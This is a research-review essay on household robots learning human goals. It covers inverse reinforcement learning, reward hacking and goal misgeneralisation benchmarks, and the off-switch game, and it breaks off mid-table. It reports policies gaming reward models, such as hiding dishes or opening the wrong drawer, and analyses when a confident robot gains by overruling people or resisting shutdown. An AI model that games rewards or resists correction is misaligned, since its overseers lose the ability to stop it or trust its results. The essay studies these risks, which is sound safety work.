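Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the changes to a reward function that do not affect how it ranks all policies. These are multiplying every reward by the same positive number, adding shaping rewards, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. A robot that learns the altered reward will act just as well, as long as its surroundings stay the same.

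Moving reward between outcomes can do harm when the surroundings change. Suppose an ordinary glass spills once in 200 crossings of the laptop. A penalty of 10 points per crossing and a penalty of 2,000 points per spill then have the same average, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the owner carry that glass. With other glasses they differ a lot:

| Glass | Chance of a spill | Average penalty at 10 per crossing | Average penalty at 2,000 per spill |
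|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 200 | 10 | 10 |
| With a lid | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Full to the brim | 1 in 20 | 10 | 100 |

The robot learns even less from a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. If the way round takes three extra seconds and each second loses a point, the demonstrator will take it whether the penalty for crossing is 4 points or 400, so the robot learns only that the penalty is more than 3 points.

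An engineer can learn more about the penalty by watching the same person in different surroundings. If the penalty lies between 0 and 16, the engineer could move the laptop so that the detour takes 8 extra seconds, then 4 or 12 depending on what the owner does, and find the penalty to within a point in four trials. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version. A learner that can choose any dynamics for its experiments can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and the number of experiments grows only logarithmically. For people who choose noisily, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple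 Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for this that engineers can check. It also shows when a robot can act optimally in a new place without having identified the reward, which is all a household robot needs.

These results assume that the robot knows how the person turns a goal into action, but it may not even know what the person believes. An owner who goes round the laptop, for example, might wrongly believe that the floor beside it is slippery. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world can't be determined from its behaviour, and what this means for predicting what the agent will do when its surroundings change.

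### The salad and the cake

Someone walks past the salad and takes the cake. They may want cake, or they may want to eat salad and be weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour, mistakes included. The robot sees only the result, p(R). Several pairs give the same result:

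| What the person wants | How they choose | What they take | What a helpful robot would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Takes what they want most | Cake | Cake |
| Salad | Gives in to temptation | Cake | Salad |
| Salad | Always takes what they want least | Cake | Salad |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to the cake regardless | Cake | Either |

Watching a thousand more dinners like this one wouldn't reveal the person's goal. A different menu might rule out a particular theory of temptation, but it could never rule out a goal. Any complete record of behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the person's planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. The problem remains even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

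Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has the true goal and planner can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. The shortest description of the true pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
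2. "This person wants nothing and simply behaves like this" takes only slightly more space than the behaviour itself. So it is close to the shortest explanation possible.
3. Reversing every reward and having the planner seek the lowest score adds two minus signs. The behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly longer, but the goal is now the opposite of the true one.
4. The true pair is probably longer than the empty one in step 2, because it also has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

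The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgment varies from one occasion to another.

If a robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function would make its shortfall from the best possible result at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers must supply "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't provide these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about who is being weak-willed.

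The argument also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour. "I wish I'd had the salad" is useful evidence only to a robot that assumes people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, and a robot can learn a great deal with a few like it. The result rules out learning goals from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the extra assumptions have to be elaborate.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

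Any assumption about how people choose will be wrong in its details. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, even a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of recorded movements, there could be a person who differs from the robot's model as little as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person's habits differ from the model only at the exact movements in the recordings. For example, they might be unusually likely to move a glass exactly 4.137 cm.

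Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely, and they proved a reassuring result for more ordinary ones. It requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. Then

average (error in the reward)² ≤ (2/c) × (mismatch between the model and the person)

where the mismatch is an average over the situations the person gets into, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. Halving the mismatch halves the bound.

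The researchers tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and with recordings of ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the researchers made their model of the player less like a near-perfect pilot and more like the real players. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so the results are weak evidence about a household with dozens of concerns.

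Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues compare rewards number by number. A reward of 0.001 for an outcome is numerically close to −0.001, but the two lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1.

| What the robot gets wrong about the person | Possible error in the inferred reward |
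|---|---|
| How noisy their choices are (β) | None |
| How much they discount later rewards (γ) | At least 0.5, however small the mistake |
| How their actions affect the world | At least 0.5, however small the mistake |
| Small unspecified differences in behaviour | Close to 1 |

The result for discounting follows from the shaping theorem. If a person has γ = 0.99, adding a shaping term to their reward with a potential of 10,000 when a cup is in the sink doesn't change their behaviour, because the term cancels out. But if a robot assumes γ = 0.98 and plans with it, the term doesn't fully cancel, leaving 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points for every step that ends with the cup in the sink. The original and shaped rewards then favour different behaviour from the robot. Since the person behaves the same way under both, the robot infers the same reward either way and must be badly wrong in one of the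 two cases. A smaller error in γ doesn't avoid the problem, because the potential can be larger.

A wrong β is harmless only if the whole reward is free to change scale, because the error then multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. The laptop example deducted a fixed one point per second, so its scale could not change. If an owner's choices favour the long path by odds of about 1,100 to 1, a robot that assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of 10, and one that assumes β = 0.1 infers a penalty of 73.

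The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with a hidden 10,000-point potential that no family has. They suggest that restricting the candidates might remove some of the trouble, if the true reward is still among them. The results of Hong and colleagues are probably the better guide for a robot that learns a few weights on familiar features. A reward model with billions of parameters doesn't have the protection of such a restricted set of candidates.

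### Better assumptions

A person's mistakes make it much less difficult to infer their goal if the robot models those mistakes correctly. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

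Engineers can write known biases into the model. Many psychologists describe people as discounting hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay of D days feels worth r/(1 + kD). Suppose that k is 1, cake gives 6 points immediately and salad gives 10 points of well-being a day later. At the table, cake feels worth 6 and salad 10/2 = 5, so the person chooses cake. Three days earlier, when writing the shopping list, the same person chooses salad, because cake feels worth 6/4 = 1.5 and salad 10/5 = 2. The usual model, which discounts by a constant factor per day, never produces such a reversal, so the reversal is evidence of the bias. Whether the robot should follow the earlier choice or the later one is still a normative question.

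Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews models of this kind, including some for attitudes to risk, and holds that none will ever be free of error. It also notes that a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

A robot can at least work out whether it has seen enough demonstrations, given its assumptions. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh and colleagues (2022) have the robot use its belief about the reward to calculate a limit that its shortfall will very probably not exceed. After one demonstration in the laptop example, the robot takes the long path and has a 4.5% chance of wasting 3 points. A second demonstration cuts that chance to about 0.2%, which is enough if its engineers want 99% confidence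 of losing nothing. In simulation, robots needed fewer demonstrations if they could request them for particular situations. But a robot that never considered the chair as an explanation would become confident just as quickly.

Large language models are the newest source of assumptions. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to interpret a demonstration together with a vague remark. For example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug and says "Stay away". The language model compares the path with the shortest one, infers which object the person meant, and marks which of 19 measurements matter. Training then penalises the reward model if changes to the other measurements affect its score.

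The language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. When the instructions were clear, an earlier method that fed the words to the reward model needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Deleting the unmarked measurements outright worked poorly, because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones. The simulated people had arbitrary tastes, such as wanting the mug close to the laptop, so the experiment tested a language model's ability to interpret remarks more than its knowledge of what people usually want.

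*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), published in March, relies more on knowledge of what people ordinarily want. It shows a language model what a person did and what a default controller would have done, then asks what intention explains the difference. If the person kept coffee away from a laptop, the model should infer "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When a new object appears, the model decides whether it plays the same role as one from training, and the learned reward applies unchanged. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT picked the preferred of two movements more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. The gain over the next-best method was 7% on two tasks and 20% on the other two. GIFT also worked on a real robot arm, which correctly treated modelling clay as an art supply after being shown paintbrushes.

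Both methods received tidy descriptions of the scene, and neither can yet decline to answer when its confidence is low. The GIFT study also used intentions that most people would recognise. FLEX, which relies on similar common sense, failed on personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a family most needs to teach.

Language models may also share people's tendency to overestimate how rational others are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the highest average payout, while real people's choices correlated at only 0.48. In a second test, the models were shown which sweets someone had chosen and judged how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one of them. GPT-4o's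 ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's own, because people make the same mistake when they interpret others' choices.

So a language model can supply the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary, but it also supplies the errors in them. It would probably conclude, as many guests would, that the person who took the cake wanted cake. Those models are now more than two years old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences, but this finding is about the models' own choices, not how well they interpret people's choices.

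### Whether there is a fixed goal to find

All these replies assume that the person has a goal and the robot has to find it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as the basis of both human decisions and alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the assumptions they criticise: that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and that matching AI to preference data makes the AI safe.

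*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences through interaction, and hold different ones at different levels and over different periods. The person with the cake may want dessert tonight, better health this year and not to be someone who worries about food. None of these is obviously the real preference. If the robot serves cake every evening, the person may come to expect and enjoy it, and the robot's later observations will seem to confirm that serving cake was right. A measure that counts only satisfied preferences can't distinguish a robot that serves people well from one that has trained them to want what it provides.

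Russell, the best-known advocate of learning preferences, also counts changing preferences among the difficulties. The objection is stronger for some goals than for others. Hardly anyone's wish for a dry laptop depends on how the robot behaved last week, so treating that wish as fixed does no harm. But a family may learn only by living with the robot how much noise is acceptable while the child sleeps.

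### What would settle the practical question

We can't tell from theory how often these problems would cause trouble in real homes. Researchers could find out by recording demonstrations, corrections and remarks from a few dozen households, then training several robots on the same evidence. One robot would use the noisy-choice model, another a model with explicit biases, and a third a language model's predictions of people's intentions. A fourth would just imitate what people did. Each would then work in rooms with new layouts and objects. Owners would judge the results at the time and again a week later, and the researchers would count a ruined laptop as far worse than a slow delivery.

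Such a study should include people with unusual wishes and tasks at which people consistently make mistakes, because every method will do well when people want ordinary things and act sensibly. The researchers should also change each model's assumptions slightly, for example by assuming the owner is a little more short-sighted. If the robot's behaviour barely changes, the worst cases of Skalse and Abate matter little in practice. If it starts carrying wine over laptops, engineers shouldn't rely on inferred rewards where mistakes could do serious harm. Imitation would be preferable if it did as well in the new rooms, since it requires no assumption about why people act as they do.

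If the owner enjoys the cake on Wednesday but regrets it a week later, no research result would decide which judgment the robot should follow. The owner could tell the robot in advance which one counts, but they might give a different answer at the table.

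## Does a learned goal hold up under optimisation and in new places?

A learned goal can fit everything people have shown the robot and still go wrong later in two ways. The first is reward hacking, where the robot earns a high score without doing what people want. Suppose a reward model uses a camera above the dinner table and gives high scores when the table is bare. The robot can earn a high score by carrying the dishes to the kitchen, but also by pushing them behind the sofa, where the camera can't see them.

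Suppose a robot's reward is exactly right, but every cup on the table during training was dirty. A policy that takes dirty cups to the sink and one that takes all cups to the sink would have behaved identically and earned the same reward. In a real home, the second policy would also take away a cup of tea that someone has just poured. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The robot competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

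Engineers can catch the hidden dishes during training by looking behind the sofa, and they can fix the problem with a better reward. But the mistake about cups doesn't show up in training, and changing the reward won't help unless some of the training cups are full.

### Why more training can make the result worse

Engineers often train a policy to raise its average score while penalising it for straying from its starting behaviour. The best policy under this scheme has a simple form:

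new probability of an attempt ∝ starting probability × exp(k × score)

A weaker penalty for straying makes k larger, so k measures how hard the training optimises. In an invented example, the robot at first clears the table properly in 20% of attempts (score 0.8, because a few crumbs remain), hides the dishes in 2% (score 1.0) and makes no progress in 78% (score 0.2).

| k | Clears the table | Hides the dishes | Gets nowhere | Average score |
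|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 68% | 19% | 13% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 57% | 42% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0.97 |

An outcome becomes more common while its score is above the current average. At first the average is low, so honest clearing and hiding both increase and replace doing nothing. When k reaches about 6, the average passes 0.8, which puts honest clearing below average, and further training replaces it with hiding. The measured score rises throughout, but true success peaks at about 70% and then collapses.

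### Early cases

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp objects, an early case of reward hacking. The people comparing video clips rewarded the hand for being in front of an object, which can look much like being around it on a flat video.

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. This happened less if the coin had sometimes appeared in random places during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that a little variety could be enough, since agents trained with the coin anywhere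 in the last 20% of the level also reached coins placed elsewhere.

Reward models can also learn the wrong goal. Suppose that in every pair of clips, the better attempt happened to end with the robot standing beside the sink. A reward for standing there would fit the comparisons as well as a reward for clearing the table. Researchers call it causal confusion when the network relies on something that accompanied good results without causing them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, noisy answers and a partial view of the situation all make it worse. Policies trained on the resulting rewards moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. A reward model that generalises badly can therefore lead to reward hacking.

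### Opening the wrong drawer

Robots that practise using a vision-language model's scores as reward have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supply the reward, robots fail mainly because they find behaviour that raises predicted progress without doing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a policy learning to assemble a nut earned more and more predicted reward but never succeeded.

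Engineers who measure true success would notice failures like these. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is easier to miss because true success rises too. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. They repeated the training with RoboReward, and again with the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. They also ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

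| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer only, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer only, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

This matches the early part of the hidden-dishes example. Most failed attempts barely moved anything, so the average Robometer score before training was 0.32. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61 and successes averaged 0.64. Both scores were well above the average, so training made both kinds of attempt more common.

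The usual accuracy test hid the problem because most of the failures in it were easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

The arm learned its bad habit in simulation and then repeated it on hardware. This shows that such habits can carry over to real robots, but not how often a robot would learn them by practising in a real kitchen.

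### Moving the objects

Much of the evidence on goal misgeneralisation in current robots comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many developers report their VLAs' scores on. The test tasks match the training tasks except for barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three VLAs, with 50 attempts per task, after making larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background.

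The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* reports that moving the objects reduced the average success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from 82–99% to zero on all four groups of tasks. The average success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fell from 93–98% to 8–38%. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

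LIBERO-PRO also reported that rewording an instruction made almost no difference and that changing the task reduced success to about zero. These results were unreliable because of a mistake in the released code. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain that the code took the instruction from the name of a file, so the robot received the old instruction while the simulator scored it on the new one. After correcting this, they obtained these success rates for π0.5:

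| Group of tasks | Unchanged | Reworded | Objects swap places | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the bowl in a given location | 98.4% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Picking a given item | 98.6% | 99.0% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Different jobs in one scene | 96.4% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Longer tasks | 91.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The correction removes the most dramatic result, but success still drops by at least 45 percentage points whenever the robot has to do something different from what it did in training.

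*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose, but only to 92.4% with a new background. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with the camera moved and to 6.6% with a new starting pose. These results are little evidence about the models' goals, because a robot that can't find the cup from a new angle may still have the right goal.

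More recent models have the same weakness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies and made changes in the middle of tasks, such as moving the target while the arm was reaching for it. These changes reduced success by an average of 26.5 points. World action models lost 17 to 28 points, compared with 20 to 33 for the VLAs.

### Whether the robots ignore their instructions

Fei and colleagues also removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before at picking a given item, and they concluded that VLAs tend to ignore language. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same for those tasks, with 98.2% success without an instruction and 98.4% with one. But where ten different tasks shared one scene, success was only 10.0% without an instruction, compared with 97.9% with one. If a scene has only ever had one task, the policy can identify the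 task from the image and doesn't need to learn to use the instruction. The dinner table is such a scene if the robot has only ever cleared it.

Fang and colleagues then gave robots new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 carried out the new instruction 13.2% of the time and the old training task 60.9% of the time.

Chen and colleagues changed the instruction or the scene and examined 381 attempts by π0.5. In 69% of them, it followed a routine from its training. In 27%, it did what the changed task required, or nearly did, and in only 4% its movements became incoherent. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, 21 of 30 attempts carried out a training task that didn't belong to the scene, which a robot that ignored language wouldn't do. In nine further tests, they put the wrong object in the target's usual place and then moved it by 10 cm. The arm followed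 the wrong object to its new position every time.

So the policy uses the instruction to choose a familiar routine and its cameras to carry it out, but it doesn't reliably combine the instruction with what the cameras show to work out what is needed. This failure is much more like that of the robot that clears away a full cup than that of a clumsy robot.

Prohibitions are a particularly worrying case. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The model did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 attempts (79%), about as often as it completed ordinary instructions (78%). A detector that looks for uncertainty in the robot's actions flagged only 21% of these attempts, because a robot that does the wrong thing smoothly doesn't appear to be failing. OpenVLA dates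 from 2024, and none of the instructions in its last stage of training contained a negative. The test forbade whole tasks in a single simulated scene, so it doesn't show how a VLA would handle a restriction on how to do a task, such as "take the wine to the kitchen, but not over the laptop".

### How well the defences work

Varied training data is the main defence against goal misgeneralisation. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, which raised its overall success rate from 67.9% to 79.5% when they changed the test conditions. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

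Chen and colleagues argue that the recordings need to show the same instruction requiring different movements in different scenes. They tested this on a real UR5e arm with 400 demonstrations for each policy. With objects in new positions, a policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and one trained on four layouts succeeded in 30. Pairing demonstrations of the same instruction from different layouts in each training update raised this to 35.

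This is strong evidence that variety can matter more than quantity. But variety helps only with distinctions that the data contain. In the simulated version, a policy trained this way still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object, because every training instruction in that group involved a bowl. So the table-clearing robot would need recordings in which full cups and children's drawings stay where they are.

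A small policy can benefit too. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy with 0.21 billion parameters, trained on varied layouts and wordings, that receives object positions as a separate input. It kept most of its success rate when the target was moved by up to 28 cm along one axis, whereas π0.5 had lost almost all of its success rate by 28 cm. Its developers haven't yet tested it on a real robot.

Staying close to the starting behaviour slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In the invented example, stopping at k = 5 preserves most of the real clearing, but the robot already hides the dishes in 19% of attempts. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Staying close also doesn't stop the robot from taking the full cup, because the demonstrations showed every cup being taken.

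People can mark down hacks as they appear if the reward model is updated with new judgements as the policy changes. Without such updates, an agent playing *Pong* learned to keep rallies going endlessly. But people judging from the camera above the table would still reward a robot for hiding dishes, even with regular updates.

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores engineers combine, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. The drawer results give a reason to doubt this, because Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores to the wrong drawer even though different teams built them. The average of their scores would have been 0.78 for wrong-drawer attempts and about 0.56 for all attempts, so training on it would probably still have encouraged the mistake. Models that all use the same camera would also agree about the bare table.

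Human audits work best before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose recording 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, having people or a simulator label them, and checking whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. This check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. It also takes far less work than labelling a whole training run, one of which involved 5,040 attempts. The audit could still miss a rare hack. If the robot hides dishes in 2% of its early attempts, an auditor has to check about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

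If the check finds a problem, engineers have to change the reward. In simulation, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place after each attempt, then had Robometer score new images of the result. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer looked untouched. Policies trained this way opened only the wrong drawer in 16.0% of simulated attempts and 10.8% of real ones, about as often as policies trained with the simulator's own record.

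This removes the reward for moving the wrong object but adds no penalty. If the robot had thrown away the child's drawing, the new images would show the drawing back on the table.

### Which approaches are most exposed

Robots that optimise a learned score are the most exposed to reward hacking, whether the score comes from an inferred reward function or a vision-language model. Planners can exploit errors in the world model as well as in the cost function. A policy that only imitates people has no score to exploit, so its main risk is goal misgeneralisation. Practice with success labels, as in RECAP, adds some risk of hacking because the policy can learn to meet the criteria for success without doing what people want.

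With written instructions, the weak point is turning words into movement. The reasoning model may interpret "only the dirty cups" correctly but pass the instruction to a VLA that runs its usual routine. A robot that tracks several candidate goals is somewhat protected, because it can detect that its training never distinguished dirty cups from all cups, but only if both goals are among its candidates.

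### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A low success rate in a new place doesn't show whether the robot had the wrong goal or just couldn't do the task. To find out, engineers need a situation in which the intended goal and its likely rival require different actions. They could put one dirty cup and one full cup on the table and run many trials:

| Dirty cup | Full cup | Likely explanation |
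|---|---|---|
| Goes to the sink | Stays | The right goal |
| Goes to the sink | Goes to the sink | The wrong goal, pursued competently |
| The gripper misses it | The gripper misses it | A lack of skill |
| Stays | Stays | Unclear, so test again with only dirty cups |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same logic to simulated agents. It checks that they perform well where the two goals agree, and that they score highly on the rival goal where the goals differ.

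Engineers also need to know how often the robot would do the right thing by accident. In one experiment from *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels even though it didn't seek the coin out. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%.

The new task must also be possible. π0.5 succeeded in only 11% of attempts at the new item-picking tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that was given every object's position, and it completed 90 of 100 attempts at the same tasks, so the tasks were possible.

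A more direct test is to change the goal inside the network. Srivastava and Aqlan added a fixed pattern of numbers to OpenVLA's internal activity at the words of the instruction, and the robot carried out a different task in 12 of 18 attempts. If a change like this makes a failing robot succeed, the robot already had the skill.

To detect reward hacking, engineers can compare the judge's score with an independent measure of success, as *SOLE-R1* does. If both are low, the reward may be too weak or noisy to learn from. If the score is high but success is low, the policy is exploiting the judge. At the dinner table, the independent measure could be a count of the plates in the kitchen.

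## Will the robot ask, stop and accept correction?

Testing won't catch every wrong goal, so the people around a robot need to be able to stop it. Suppose the robot picks up a full cup of tea and its owner says "stop". If its only goal is to get cups into the sink, it has a reason to carry on, because it can't move cups once it has stopped. Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

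### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot that serves a person's interests has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know exactly. It has three choices:

- act at once without consulting the person, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
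- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

As in any assistance game, the robot and the person share the payoff. Suppose the robot is about to throw away a sheet of paper. With probability 0.6 it is rubbish and removing it is worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it is the child's drawing and removing it is worth −10. Then:

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
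- switching off is worth 0
- waiting for a person who judges perfectly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better than the next-best choice by 4 points, the average harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A perfect judge allows only good actions and presses the switch only to prevent bad ones, so a robot that shares the person's interests gains by stopping when the switch is pressed.

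Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by acting without the person. Sometimes we want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

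### Confidence and trust

The result changes with the robot's confidence. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the probability that the person is wrong, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
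|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

So the robot's incentive to defer weakens as it learns. Few people get 99 out of 100 snap decisions right, so a robot that is 99% confident will often have a reason to overrule them. If its confidence is justified, overruling them is also better for them. But if the robot is 99% confident and right only 60% of the time, acting alone is actually worth 2, while waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time would have been worth 5.

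Engineers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that if people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. They also studied how the robot's performance gets worse when its model of the person is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

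### When the true goal isn't on the list

The robot's doubt helps only if it covers the right possibilities. If the robot is unsure only about the laptop penalty and the owner says "stop" as it throws away the drawing, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

Carey (2017) made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using the example of a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a minus sign has become a plus, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. Such a robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and whatever it learns about them. The person then loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain from all the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

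If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. However, this works only if the faulty robot can't avoid the situations in which the command takes effect. Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing its job. If it exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, the robot will avoid the button for even the slightest benefit.

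Carey concluded that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. People usually press a shutdown button because something else has already failed, and that is when a button that works only if the robot's beliefs about the person are sound is least reliable.

### When the robot sees what the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files by running a program. The person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the program:

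| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

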